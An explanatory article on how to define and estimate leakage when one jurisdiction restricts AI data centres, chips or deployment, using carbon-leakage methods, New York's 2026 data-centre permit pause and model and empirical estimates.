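# Measuring leakage when one jurisdiction restricts AI development or deployment

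## What leakage is and how a leakage rate is calculated

Leakage is activity that rises outside a jurisdiction because of a restriction inside it. Economists developed the idea for climate policy, where a carbon tax in one country can push steelmaking and its emissions into another. Governments that restrict artificial intelligence face a similar problem. For example, a state might forbid large new data centres, the buildings full of servers on which companies train and run AI models. The ban's effect on the world's total computing depends on how much of the forbidden capacity companies build elsewhere, which the leakage rate measures.

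Leakage became a practical question in New York on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. It is the first statewide moratorium of its kind in the United States, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's briefing *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but the order has no end date and runs until a state agency finishes an environmental study. An opinion piece that month, AlleyWatch's *New York Just Declared War on the Future* (2026), argued that every gigawatt the state turns away "gets built in Virginia, Texas, Georgia — or overseas."

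That amounts to a claim that the leakage rate is exactly 1. The claim may be right, but it needs evidence, and courts have sometimes required it. *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law* (Pirlot, 2024) describes a case in which the Dutch government defended a modest climate target by pointing to leakage. In 2018 the Court of Appeal of The Hague found that the state had failed to substantiate the risk.

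### The formula

The IPCC (2007), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. The definition carries over to any activity. Write R for the reduction at home and I for the increase elsewhere, counting in both cases only the change that the rule causes. Then:

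L = I / R

Net reduction worldwide = R − I = R(1 − L)

Take a rule that lowers data-centre capacity at home by 100 megawatts.

| Leakage rate | Change elsewhere | Net change worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 20 MW less | 120 MW less |
| 0 | none | 100 MW less |
| 0.25 | 25 MW more | 75 MW less |
| 1 | 100 MW more | none |
| 1.3 | 130 MW more | 30 MW more |

If the leakage rate is between 0 and 1, the rule reduces the activity worldwide, but by less than the domestic figures suggest. The 0.25 in the table is the average rate for carbon that Misch and Wingender (2021) estimated in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* across the countries they studied. At that rate, a country that cuts 100 tons can expect emissions abroad to rise by 25 tons. At a rate of 1, the rule changes only where the activity happens. Above 1, it increases the activity worldwide, which could happen with computing if a developer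 who loses a cramped site near a city builds a larger one where land and power cost less. Below 0, the rule reduces the activity more worldwide than it does at home.

Forestry provides a real example of the calculation. When the US government protected old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest, the annual timber harvest there fell by about 2.1 billion board-feet. *It's time to fix the biodiversity leak*, by Balmford, Ball and colleagues, cites an analysis which found that softwood harvests elsewhere in North America rose by 1.7 billion board-feet as a result. Dividing 1.7 by 2.1 gives a leakage rate of 0.81. This rate covers only one continent, and any extra felling in Scandinavia, for example, would raise it. Readers therefore need to know how far "elsewhere" extends. For New York, it could mean the neighbouring states, the rest of the country or the rest of the world, and the leakage rate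 can differ for each.

In one situation the rate follows from the structure of the market, without any estimation. European power stations and factories emit under a common cap, so if one member state forces its own plants to emit less, the permits they no longer need can go to plants in other member states. Economists call this the waterbed effect: press down in one place and the water rises in another. While the cap stays fixed, leakage inside the system is 1. (The European Union has since weakened the effect, Pirlot notes, with a reserve that can take surplus permits off the market.)

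Computing may also have a waterbed effect, in which a local restriction moves activity elsewhere without reducing the total. If chipmakers are already selling every AI chip they can produce, a ban on data centres in one state changes where next year's chips go but not how many there are, so leakage counted in chips will be close to 1. If chips are plentiful but grid connections are scarce, closing off one state's grid removes something developers cannot easily replace, and leakage should be lower. Much of the disagreement over whether a local ban works is therefore about which input is scarce, and for how long.

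### What to count

The formula needs a unit, and the right one depends on what the rule restricts. AI restrictions fall roughly into three groups.

Compute limits cap the size of data centres, the number of chips, or the amount of calculation that may go into training a single model. The natural units are megawatts of electrical capacity, chips, and training computation (the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run). Because chips differ widely in computing power, analysts often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, one of which is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. All these quantities count towards the place where the hardware is located.

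A deployment ban forbids a company from offering an AI service to people in a given place. Leakage from such a ban is better measured in users or queries, counted where the user is, because the servers may have been in another country before the ban.

Model-access controls restrict who may use a particular model or download its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it independently. Leakage from these controls can also be measured in users or queries, but the count must include close substitutes. If 10,000 developers lose access to one model and 9,000 of them switch to a comparable model from a foreign company, a count limited to the first model would miss those 9,000.

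Two tests help in choosing among units. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that a taxed quantity be observable, meaning that someone can verify it from records, and that it track the harm the policy is aimed at. The tests often conflict. Electricity is easy to meter but is a poor guide to what the servers were doing. Training computation is closer to many of the worries about advanced AI. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies renting out computing power can probably tell large-scale training from ordinary use and work out how much computation a customer consumed, largely from information they already hold. These companies cannot see finer details, such as what data went into a model, without access to the customer's own code and files.

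A single event can have different leakage rates depending on the unit of measurement. Suppose a state blocks a 100-megawatt site that would have held 70,000 H100-equivalents, and the developer builds 80 megawatts in another state instead. Construction there starts later, so the site gets newer chips that do 1.5 times as much computing per megawatt, giving it a capacity of 84,000 H100-equivalents. In megawatts, the leakage rate is 0.8. In computing capacity, it is 1.2, and the world has more computing than it would have had without the ban. In users, the rate may be undefined, because residents of the first state keep using the same chatbots from servers across the border and R is zero.

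All of these figures are valid, but an official worried about the electricity grid needs the first, while one worried about the pace of AI development needs the second. Sijm and colleagues similarly concluded, in a 2004 review of carbon leakage summarised by the IPCC, that a simple indicator of leakage is not enough to make policy on.

### How activity moves

| Channel | What happens | Example under a limit on computing |
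|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Firms, machines or staff move to another jurisdiction | A developer takes a planned site to the next state |
| Remote access | People inside the restricted place use computing or models located outside it | A laboratory keeps its researchers at home and rents servers abroad |
| Cheaper inputs for others | Lower demand at home frees supplies or lowers their price | Buyers abroad take the chips that home buyers no longer order |
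| Redeployment | Equipment stays in use but switches to an unregulated purpose | Chips barred from training large models answer users' queries instead |
| Negative leakage | The activity falls elsewhere too | A company applies the home limit at all its sites |

Relocation is the channel that politicians talk about, and it is the easiest to see because a company that moves can be identified and usually announces the move. Remote access is less visible because a developer can train a model in another country without moving its staff or offices. AI developers already rent much of their computing from cloud providers because building a data centre costs so much up front.

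Leakage through prices is even harder to trace. Balmford and colleagues distinguish "activity-shifting" leakage, in which the people under the restriction go elsewhere, from "market" leakage, in which the restriction changes prices and other people respond, who may be far away and may never have heard of the rule. A limit on computing at home can make chips cheaper for foreign buyers. It can also make computing services more expensive, which rewards anyone abroad who adds capacity. A count of companies that relocated would miss both effects.

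Redeployment fits the word "outside" only loosely, because the machines move beyond the scope of the rule without crossing a border. Climate researchers allow for this. IPBES's *leakage effect*, a glossary entry that the intergovernmental biodiversity panel took from the IPCC's 2014 assessment, covers increases outside "the jurisdiction/sector" and applies at any level from a single project to a world region. Whether redeployment matters depends on the purpose of the rule. A limit on training meant to slow the development of more capable models still largely works if the chips go on to serve existing ones, but a limit meant to save electricity fails completely.

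Economists have found a mechanism for negative leakage that does not depend on anyone's good will. *Negative Leakage* (Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, 2014) analyses a model in which one sector of an economy pays a carbon tax. That sector's product becomes more expensive, so customers turn to the other sector and emissions there rise, which is ordinary leakage. But the taxed firms also replace carbon with clean inputs such as capital, which they draw away from the untaxed sector, so that sector shrinks. In the working-paper version, Fullerton, Karney and Baylis wrote that the second effect could outweigh the first and lower emissions in both sectors. The parallel in AI would be a laboratory that is not allowed to buy more chips and hires engineers to get more out of those it has, leaving its rivals abroad short of engineers. Whether this happens on any scale is an open question. The leakage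 rate could also be negative for a simpler reason, because a company might find it cheaper to follow one worldwide standard than several.

### Weighting leakage by harm

A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it leaves the chimney, so in climate policy a count of tons is already a count of harm. Few other activities are so convenient. Harm-weighted leakage corrects for the difference:

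Harm-weighted leakage = L × (harm per unit elsewhere / harm per unit at home)

Suppose a rule has a leakage rate of 0.5, and each megawatt that appears elsewhere does three times the damage of a megawatt at home. Harm-weighted leakage is then 1.5, so the rule increases total harm even though it reduces total computing. In general, a rule with leakage rate L does net damage when activity elsewhere is more than 1/L times as harmful per unit as activity at home. Readers can use this threshold to check arguments that a rule will push activity to riskier places. With leakage of 0.25, the activity elsewhere would have to be more than four times as harmful, while with leakage of 0.8, just over 1.25 times is enough.

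Conservation offers the clearest example. Balmford and colleagues compare two hypothetical projects, each of which returns 1,000 square kilometres of farmland to nature. They assume that other countries replace all the lost crops, so the leakage rate is 1 in both cases. In Brazil the land grew soy, and production shifts mostly to countries with fewer species at risk, such as Argentina and the United States. In the United Kingdom it grew wheat, barley and oilseed rape, and most of the replacement imports come from places richer in wildlife, above all Australia. The Brazilian project still helps global biodiversity, while the British one harms it. Mongabay's *Conservation in wealthy nations may worsen global biodiversity loss, study finds* (2025) reports a factor of five in each direction. If these figures are read as ratios of loss abroad to gain at home, harm-weighted leakage is near 0.2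 for Brazil and near 5 for Britain, even though leakage in units of food is identical. Balmford and colleagues call their analysis deliberately simplified, and full replacement is a strong assumption, but the contrast does not depend on it, since Britain's figure would still be 2.5 with half the displacement.

For AI, the harm ratio depends on the type of harm, even for a single relocated data centre. New York's order addresses effects on the grid, water, air quality and host communities. If a site moves from a place short of water to one with plenty, the ratio for water is below 1, and the state's residents avoid the burden whatever the leakage rate. The danger of an AI system escaping human control may well depend on who supervises the servers, but not on where they are.

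On that last point, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the ratio is above 1. It reasons that if governments restrict access to models and computing without offering a supervised alternative, users will move from services that someone can at least partly audit to offshore providers and illicit suppliers. Heim and colleagues give a milder warning that AI activity could move to jurisdictions with looser oversight unless many countries adopt the scheme they propose. Both arguments address the direction of the effect but not its size. Estimating the ratio would require evidence on how often misuse or accidents happen under each kind of oversight, per user or per unit of computation.

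Another difficulty is that the formula treats harm as proportional to activity. This is reasonable for electricity, but much less so for the release of a dangerous model, a harm that *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes as irreversible. If a rule stops ten training runs and one of them goes ahead abroad, leakage is 0.1. If that run produces the dangerous model the rule was meant to prevent, the low rate understates how much of the harm remains.

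### Leakage and evasion

Some restrictions aim to change what happens abroad in the first place. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the reduction it wants is in China. For such a rule the leakage rate has no sensible reading: American buyers may take the chips that Chinese buyers cannot, and the US government would count that as success. The relevant figure is the evasion rate, the share of the restricted good or service that its targets obtain anyway:

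Evasion rate = amount the targets obtain despite the rule / amount they would have obtained without it

Suppose Chinese companies would have bought 100,000 chips of a restricted type without export controls. Under the controls, they smuggle in 20,000 and rent the use of another 15,000 in data centres abroad. Evasion is 0.2 if measured in chips delivered, or 0.35 if measured in computing, which includes the rented chips. If the companies also buy 30,000 weaker chips that the rule does not cover, those belong in neither figure because they are substitutes for the restricted good. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes researchers who list smuggling, uncontrolled chips and cloud computing together as ways around controls. Counting all three as evasion would overstate how badly a control leaks. Working out how much computing the target country ends up with still requires a separate estimate of substitution.

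Under this distinction, residents who use a virtual private network, which disguises their location, to reach a chatbot their government has banned are engaged in evasion, because use has not fallen at home or risen anywhere else. A laboratory that rents foreign servers because of a compute limit is doing something technically similar, but this counts as leakage because the rule restricted machines on home soil and the use of machines elsewhere has risen.

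### What would have happened otherwise

R and I are both differences between what happened and what would have happened without the rule. The latter, called the counterfactual, cannot be observed, and most of the work in estimating leakage goes into constructing it.

Existing figures tend to mislead when used as substitutes for an estimate of the capacity a restriction prevented. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of large new loads to New York's grid, more than 8 of which joined the queue in 2025. Some of that capacity might not have been built in New York even without the order, because developers can file requests in several places and build in one, and some projects fail for lack of money or customers.

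A plain before-and-after comparison has the opposite weakness. Suppose a state had 400 megawatts of data centres before its rule and 430 two years later. Capacity grew, so the comparison shows no reduction, even if similar states without a rule grew from 400 to 480 on average over the same period. Difference-in-differences, the standard remedy, subtracts the other states' change from the restricted state's: 30 minus 80 is −50, so the estimated reduction at home is 50 megawatts. This removes the effect of anything that affected all the states alike, such as a boom in AI investment or a shortage of transformers. The method assumes that the restricted state would have grown as the others did without the rule, which nobody can fully verify. If the comparison states received projects that the restricted state turned away, their growth is inflated and the method overstates R.

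Misch and Wingender use a related but more elaborate comparison. With data on 21 sectors in 38 countries, they remove changes that affected a whole country in a given year and changes that affected a whole sector worldwide. They then examine how emissions moved with the remaining changes in energy prices, which are specific to a single sector in a country, such as its chemical industry.

The starting date also matters, because people who see a rule coming act early, and a "before" figure that includes their rush is too high. Economists call the climate version of this the "green paradox", in which fuel producers who expect a strict policy later extract more now. In New York, Hochul's order left little room for a rush because it took effect at once and exempted only applications that the state had already judged complete. A broader bill that passed on June 4, 2026 would exempt projects that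 have begun construction by the time it takes effect, according to DLA Piper. A developer who expects that bill to become law has a reason to break ground quickly.

Estimating the increase elsewhere requires its own counterfactual, which is usually harder to build than the one for the restricting jurisdiction. Fifty megawatts is a large share of what one small state might add in two years, but when spread across Virginia, Texas and Georgia, it can't be distinguished from ordinary variation.

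### When a rule barely binds

A leakage rate is unreliable when the reduction at home is small, because it divides one uncertain number by another. Suppose the best estimate of the increase elsewhere is 20 megawatts. If the reduction at home was 200 megawatts, leakage is 0.1. If it was 20, leakage is 1, and if it was 2, leakage is 10. A slightly wrong estimate might even show the rule raising capacity at home by 5 megawatts, which gives a rate of −4 and looks like large negative leakage when it is only noise. Misch and Wingender note that if a policy has no effect on emissions at home, the confidence interval for the leakage rate can include any value from minus infinity to plus infinity. They also criticise empirical work that measures the effect on trade but ignores the effect at home, since a small change in trade is compatible with either low or high leakage.

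New York's order could easily have this problem. The state "has not been a destination for the largest hyperscale data centers", according to the Associated Press report *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (ABC11, 2026). The order leaves local permits alone and excludes facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A pause of about a year may also only delay some projects, in which case R would be sizeable in 2027 and close to zero by 2030.

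An estimate for a rule like this should therefore give the two quantities separately, in megawatts and with margins of error, before it gives any ratio. AlleyWatch's claim could be accurate even if little capacity moved. If the order stops 30 megawatts that developers would otherwise have built, a leakage rate of 1 means that 30 megawatts went elsewhere, out of a queue of nearly 12,000 megawatts.

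## Model forecasts of leakage, from carbon prices to compute limits

A government still deciding on a rule can't compare outcomes before and after it, so it has to rely on forecasts. Most forecasts of carbon leakage come from general equilibrium models, which simulate linked markets in many countries and let prices adjust everywhere after a policy changes in one place. Much of the leakage in these models comes from a fall in the world price of fuel. A limit on computing could lower the world price of AI chips in the same way, so the carbon forecasts are a useful starting point.

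### From a carbon price to a leakage rate

The modeller starts with baseline accounts of what each industry in each country produced, bought, traded and burned in a single year. The modeller then adds elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and sellers react to prices. (A demand elasticity of 0.5 means that purchases fall by 0.5% when the price rises by 1%.) The modeller sets the remaining parameters so that the model reproduces the baseline year, then introduces the policy, such as a carbon price in Europe. The computer finds new prices at which supply equals demand in every market. To calculate leakage, the modeller adds up emissions in the countries without the policy, subtracts what those countries emit in a run with no carbon price anywhere, and divides the difference by the reduction in Europe.

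Both runs use the same model, so they differ only in the policy. Such a controlled comparison is never possible with real data, but the estimate is only as accurate as the model.

Rutherford (2021), in *Yet More with Market Equilibrium Models*, teaches the method with a spreadsheet of the world coal market, in which some countries tax coal and others do not. A two-region version can be worked by hand. Suppose the world uses 100 units of coal a year at a price of 1, half of it in a coalition of countries and half elsewhere. The supply elasticity is 2 and the demand elasticity is 0.5, in line with the values Rutherford assumes. If the coalition taxes its own users 1 per unit, they buy less, and the price that mines receive falls to 0.9, where supply and demand match again. Coalition users pay 1.9 including the tax and cut their use from 50 units to 27.5. Users elsewhere pay 0.9 and increase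 theirs from 50 units to 52.5. The leakage rate is 2.5 / 22.5, or 0.11.

A general equilibrium model does this for all markets together, so it also captures a second route, through competitiveness. When steel from the coalition becomes more expensive, buyers switch to foreign steel, and emissions rise in the countries that make it. *Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2026) simulated climate policy in the European Union and found that the fuel route outweighs the competitiveness route unless fuel supply responds strongly to price and fuel demand responds only weakly. It also showed that the two routes reinforce each other.

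### What the carbon models forecast

*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) pooled 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 modelling studies. Without measures against leakage, the estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14% (0.14 in the formula above). With a border carbon adjustment, which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, the typical range was −5% to 15%, with a mean of 6%. The highest single estimate was 41%.

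The agreement among the 310 estimates is weaker evidence than it might appear. Fourteen of the 25 studies appeared in one special issue, and nearly all the general equilibrium models used the same trade database, GTAP. Branger and Quirion also point out that modellers compare their results with the existing literature and can change their models' settings, which may make their forecasts more alike. The next section covers studies of what happened after real carbon prices took effect, which provide a separate check.

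A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found higher rates in forecasts for schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Across 25 studies, the rates ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%.

| | Branger and Quirion | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 14% without border adjustment, 6% with it | 27% |
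| Full range | 2% to 41% without border adjustment, −41% to 27% with it | −8% to 90% |
| Effect of covering another 10% of world emissions | about 1 point lower | about 5 points lower |
| Effect of a measure against leakage | 6 points lower | 9 points lower |
| General equilibrium models compared with others | 6 points higher (without border adjustment) | 17 points higher in the others |

Part of the gap probably reflects differences in the policies each sample covers. Chen and colleagues include regional schemes such as California's, for which one model forecast leakage of 45%, largely because electricity crosses state lines easily. They suspect that regional schemes leak more than national ones, although their regression found no significant difference. Leakage can also be high for a small country that shares climate policies with its neighbours. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy*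 (2020) puts leakage from a Danish economy-wide carbon tax at about 70% and attributes this to the European Union's climate policies.

A model's leakage rate depends more on which routes the model includes than on its type. In the last row of the table, general equilibrium models give higher rates than other models in one review and lower rates in the other, because the other models differ between the reviews. In Branger and Quirion's sample, they mostly simulate a few heavy industries and leave out the world fuel market, which is the larger route. Many of those in the newer review simulate energy markets, where leakage tends to be high.

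### Which assumptions move the result

In both reviews, leakage is lower when more of the world adopts a policy, because activity has fewer places to move to. Branger and Quirion's regression predicts leakage of 17% if Europe acts alone and 10% if most industrialised countries and China join, but the 95% confidence interval for the larger coalition runs from −3% to 22%. Leakage can depend as much on which countries join as on how many. Chen and colleagues cite a model in which leakage through competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% when China joins Europe's effort, because China has a large market and a lot of energy-intensive industry.

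Leakage through the competitiveness route depends on trade elasticities. Most models treat a German steel beam and a Turkish one as similar but not identical products, and the Armington elasticity measures how readily buyers switch between them. Moving from low to high values raises forecast leakage by about 3 percentage points in Branger and Quirion's regression. They also wanted to test the elasticity of fuel supply, which other researchers consider decisive, but most of the studies did not report it.

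How a model represents mines and oil wells can change its leakage forecast. Boeters and Bollen (2012), in *Fossil Fuel Supply, Leakage and the Effectiveness of Border Measures*, explain that most models treat the natural resource as a fixed input. Supply then becomes less responsive to price as a coalition grows and cuts emissions more deeply, and leakage from each further cut rises sharply. When they held the supply elasticity constant instead, leakage rates were more stable.

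Models disagree on whether deeper emissions cuts raise or lower the leakage rate. In one model, Europe's leakage rate falls from 32% to 27% as its target rises from a 10% cut to a 30% cut, while in another it rises from 15% to 21%. Both the leaked amount and the domestic reduction grow with the target, and theory doesn't determine which grows faster.

Border adjustment lowers leakage in every matched pair of scenarios that Branger and Quirion compared, but some leakage remains in most general equilibrium models because, for example, a charge on imported steel protects domestic steelmakers but doesn't stop a foreign power station from burning coal that has become cheaper. In Branger and Quirion's regression, extending the charge from heavy industry to all sectors lowers leakage by a further 11 percentage points, and refunding carbon costs to exporters lowers it by 4. Under the European Union's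 version, European producers still face a carbon cost when they sell in countries with weaker policies, as Montrone, Wehrl and Scholz (2026) note. In *Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited*, Böhringer, Dube and colleagues (2026) attribute the wide spread of published estimates to the design of the charge, the responsiveness of supply and demand, and the underlying trade data.

Large models contain so many interacting assumptions that it can be hard to tell why they produce a particular result. *A Model of the Model* (Karney, Fullerton and Baylis, 2025) suggests explaining them with small models that can be solved algebraically, and identifies seven determinants of leakage that way. A small model for AI chips needs only three numbers.

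### The price channel for AI chips

Suppose all AI chips sell in one world market at one price, and a government caps purchases at home. Let Q be the number of chips the world buys before the cap and s the share that goes to foreign buyers. Let η be the size of the foreign demand elasticity and ε the supply elasticity. The cap removes R chips of home demand, which lowers the price by a small fraction x. Foreign buyers and chipmakers then respond:

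Extra chips bought abroad = η × x × sQ

Fall in production = ε × x × Q

Every chip that home buyers give up either goes to a foreign buyer or is one that chipmakers no longer produce. R is therefore the sum of these two lines, (ε + ηs) × x × Q. Dividing the extra chips abroad by R cancels x and Q:

L = ηs / (ε + ηs)

The table applies this to a world market of 1 million chips, with s = 0.4 and η = 1. The cap cuts home demand by 90,000 chips.

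| Supply elasticity (ε) | Fall in price | Extra chips bought abroad | Fall in production | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5% | 90,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 40,000 | 50,000 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 3.75% | 15,000 | 75,000 | 0.17 |

These elasticities are illustrative, not measured from the chip market, so the table shows how the mechanism behaves and doesn't forecast the effect of any real cap. The pattern matches Böhringer and Rosendahl's result for fossil fuels, where leakage through the fuel market falls as supply becomes more responsive to price and rises as demand becomes more responsive.

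A foreign share (s) of 0.4 describes a country that buys 60% of the world's chips. For a single state such as New York, nearly all demand lies outside the jurisdiction, so s is close to 1. With the same elasticities, leakage would be 0.67 instead of 0.44 in the middle row, and 0.33 instead of 0.17 in the bottom row. Leakage is higher when the restricting jurisdiction is smaller, as with the coalition effect in the carbon models.

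When the supply elasticity is 0, leakage is 100%, which is called the waterbed effect. A chip shortage comes close to this case. Factories running at full capacity do not make fewer chips when the price falls, as long as each chip still sells for more than it costs to produce. The price may not fall at all, because the manufacturer can offer the chips to the next waiting customer at the old price. Leakage drops below 100% only once the cap frees more chips than the waiting customers want.

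The effect should weaken with time. A new chip factory takes years to build, and a manufacturer that expects lower demand may build fewer of them, so supply is more elastic over five years than over one. A cap could have a leakage rate near 1 in its first year and a much lower one later, so a forecast needs to specify the period it covers.

The formula also omits several effects, some of which would raise the leakage estimate and others lower it. One is the relocation of chip purchases. The formula assumes that home companies only buy fewer chips, but some would install them at foreign sites instead. If they move a share m of the lost purchases abroad, total leakage is m + (1 − m)L. With m at one third and L at 0.44, the total is 0.63.

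Export controls can reduce leakage by preventing some foreign buyers from buying more chips when prices fall. If half of foreign demand comes from countries that cannot legally buy the chips, and the controls hold, the 0.44 in the table falls to 0.29. A shortage of electricity abroad has a similar effect, because buyers without power for more chips gain little from a lower price. Neither constraint reduces leakage much when chip supply is fixed, because the buyers who can still install chips will take all of them.

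Economies of scale could make leakage negative. Designing an advanced chip costs a great deal before the first one is sold, and a smaller market spreads that cost over fewer units. If the long-run price rises by 1% for every 2% fall in production, ε is −2 and the formula gives a leakage rate of −0.25. The cap makes chips more expensive for everyone, so foreign buyers cut back too.

The spread of ideas matters to a government concerned with the pace of AI development. Chen and colleagues list technology as a channel of negative carbon leakage, since companies elsewhere adopt cleaner methods that regulated companies invent. Under a compute cap, negative leakage would instead occur because laboratories at home ran fewer experiments, leaving foreign developers fewer results to copy. Foreign AI capabilities could then grow more slowly even while foreign chip purchases rose, and a leakage rate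 counted in chips would not reflect that slowdown.

### Carbon prices and AI data centres

In *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?*, a study for the German Environment Agency, Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues (2025) examined whether carbon prices drive AI computing out of places such as the European Union. They calculated an upper limit on how much computing could move between existing data centres, then assessed how likely companies were to move it. They did not build an equilibrium model or estimate a leakage rate.

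For the ceiling, they took the median of several forecasts of AI's electricity use, 43 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 304 in 2028. They assumed that in 2024 companies could run 60% of training in another country, along with 40% of inference, the work of answering users' queries with a finished model. That makes 21.5 terawatt-hours movable. But work can only move to a data centre with idle chips, and the experts they interviewed put the utilisation of AI chips at 80% or more. With a fifth of capacity idle, data centres could absorb at most 8.6 terawatt-hours of shifted work in 2024 and 60.8 in 2028. (The study's figure for movable work in 2028, 138 terawatt-hours, appears to swap the weights for training and inference. Its stated assumptions give 120, but the ceiling is the same either way.)

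Their cost estimates suggest that companies had little reason to use even this much room. The rise in European carbon prices between 2018 and 2021 accounted for roughly €220 million of the about €2 billion that German data centres spent on electricity in 2022. At average US industrial prices, the same electricity would have cost about €0.75 billion. The cost gap from other causes was therefore several times larger than the part due to carbon. Electricity also makes up at most a third of the total cost of owning a data centre, so the carbon price increase added less than 4% to that total.

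One interviewee also reported that even the European energy crisis of 2022 and 2023 had not led to major shifts to shared data centres outside Europe. AI companies cared more about getting enough chips and power quickly than about small differences in price, and data protection law kept some work in Europe. Schmid and colleagues concluded that carbon pricing was likely to cause only limited leakage for the time being.

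The conclusion is plausible, but some of the evidence for it is weak. The authors say that they assumed what shares of work could move, and they relied on their own judgement to describe competition in the industry. They had no direct data on where AI computing takes place, so they assumed it is distributed like data centres in general. They finished the study in December 2024, when AI chips were scarce, and kept the 80% utilisation rate for 2028. They warn that leakage could increase if the industry overbuilds and leaves cheap idle capacity in countries with dirtier electricity, or if stronger competition makes companies more sensitive to costs.

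They also suggest extending Europe's border charge, which does not cover services, to AI computing bought from abroad. This would be difficult to enforce because a company can train a model once and copy it any number of times, and it is unclear how much of the training emissions should be assigned to each copy. A government restricting AI for reasons other than emissions could avoid that accounting problem by regulating every service sold to its residents, wherever the servers are.

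Low leakage from a carbon price does not imply low leakage from a compute cap. A company can pay a small carbon charge and stay where it is, so little computing is lost at home that could move abroad, whereas a cap removes capacity however much the company is willing to pay. Schmid and colleagues themselves mention that local moratoriums on data centres may send projects to less regulated areas. Chip scarcity reduces leakage from a carbon price, because few machines abroad are idle and able to take on existing work, but it increases leakage from a cap, because other buyers are waiting for any new chips the capped country cannot install.

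## Carbon leakage measured after the fact

Climate policies have now been in force long enough for researchers to estimate leakage from observed outcomes. Researchers do this by comparing countries and industries where policies tightened by different amounts.

### From policy stringency to a leakage rate

In *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (2025), Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu of the OECD measured carbon leakage after the fact for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020.

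The researchers began with a measure of how strict climate policy was in each country and sector. The measure covers carbon taxes and emissions trading, support for clean technology, and rules that set no price, such as emissions standards. They then estimated how much a sector's own emissions fall when its policy tightens.

They estimated the effect abroad with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the obstacles between them, such as distance. They added policy stringency to the model to test whether a country that tightens its rules then imports more "embodied" carbon than expected. Embodied carbon is what foreign factories emitted while making the imported goods. Finally, they divided the rise in embodied emissions by the fall in emissions at home.

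Suppose a country's metals industry emits 10 million tons of carbon a year, and producing the metals it imports emits 4 million tons abroad. A stricter policy cuts home emissions by 5%, or 0.5 million tons, and raises emissions from imports by 2%, or 0.08 million tons. Leakage is 0.08 / 0.5, or 16%. If imports had accounted for only 1 million tons, the same percentage changes would give leakage of 4%. This helps explain why small open economies, which import a lot relative to what they make, have some of the highest leakage rates in the study.

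Emission-intensive sectors such as basic metals also have high leakage rates, because their imports respond more strongly when policy tightens. Carbon taxes and emissions trading raised both the volume of imports and their carbon emissions per unit, while technology support and rules that don't put a price on carbon tended to make imports cleaner.

The median leakage rate was about 3% and the mean 14%, a gap that appears when most rates are low and a few are very high. For example, if eight industries out of ten had a rate of 3% and the other two had 58%, the median would be 3% and the mean 14%. The share of all emission cuts that leaked depends on how the cuts were divided among industries, so neither number gives it. In this example, about 30% would leak overall if the two leaky industries made half of the cuts, but under 6% if they made a twentieth.

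A separate OECD study of heavy industry found a similar average. *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data to track emissions from steel and cement plants in 140 countries. Each extra dollar per ton on the carbon price cut a plant's emissions by 1.3% on average, and leakage through trade offset 13% of the reduction. The working paper behind it, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, describes the 13% as a back-of-the-envelope figure. Unlike Hemmerlé and colleagues, Teusch and colleagues found no sign that countries switched to dirtier suppliers.

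Both averages are close to the 14% that Branger and Quirion found in simulations without border charges. The match is partly a coincidence, because most of those simulations include the fall in world fuel prices, which studies of trade flows leave out.

### Energy prices as a substitute for carbon prices

The 25% average from Misch and Wingender of the International Monetary Fund is well above both OECD averages. They studied energy prices because carbon prices had changed little and covered few industries. Taxes and levies explain much of the difference in energy prices between countries (80% to 90% for coal), so a rise in a sector's energy price resembles a carbon tax. In their data, a 1% rise cut a sector's emissions by 0.52% and the carbon embodied in its exports by 0.32%, but hardly changed the carbon embodied in imports.

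To get a leakage rate for a country, they converted these percentages into tons. Germany emitted 456 million tons a year. Its exports embodied 154 million tons and its imports 217 million. A 1% rise in energy prices would cut German emissions by 2.38 million tons, reduce the carbon in exports by 0.49 million and add 0.03 million to the carbon in imports. If foreign producers replace the lost exports, leakage is (0.49 + 0.03) / 2.38, or 22%.

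| | Emissions (million tons) | Carbon in exports | Carbon in imports | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,767 | 259 | 999 | 7% |
| China | 7,950 | 1,775 | 489 | 14% |
| Germany | 456 | 154 | 217 | 22% |
| Norway | 22 | 14 | 25 | 42% |
| 15 western European countries as one bloc | 1,384 | 298 | 790 | 15% |

The bloc's rate is lower than that of any of its members, because trade among them no longer counts as trade with the outside.

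Misch and Wingender had too little data to estimate each country's response separately, so they applied the same percentages to all of them. The rates in the table therefore differ only because countries trade different amounts of carbon relative to what they emit. When Misch and Wingender let the western European countries respond differently from the rest, the average rate fell from 25% to 15%, and Switzerland's fell from 46% to below zero.

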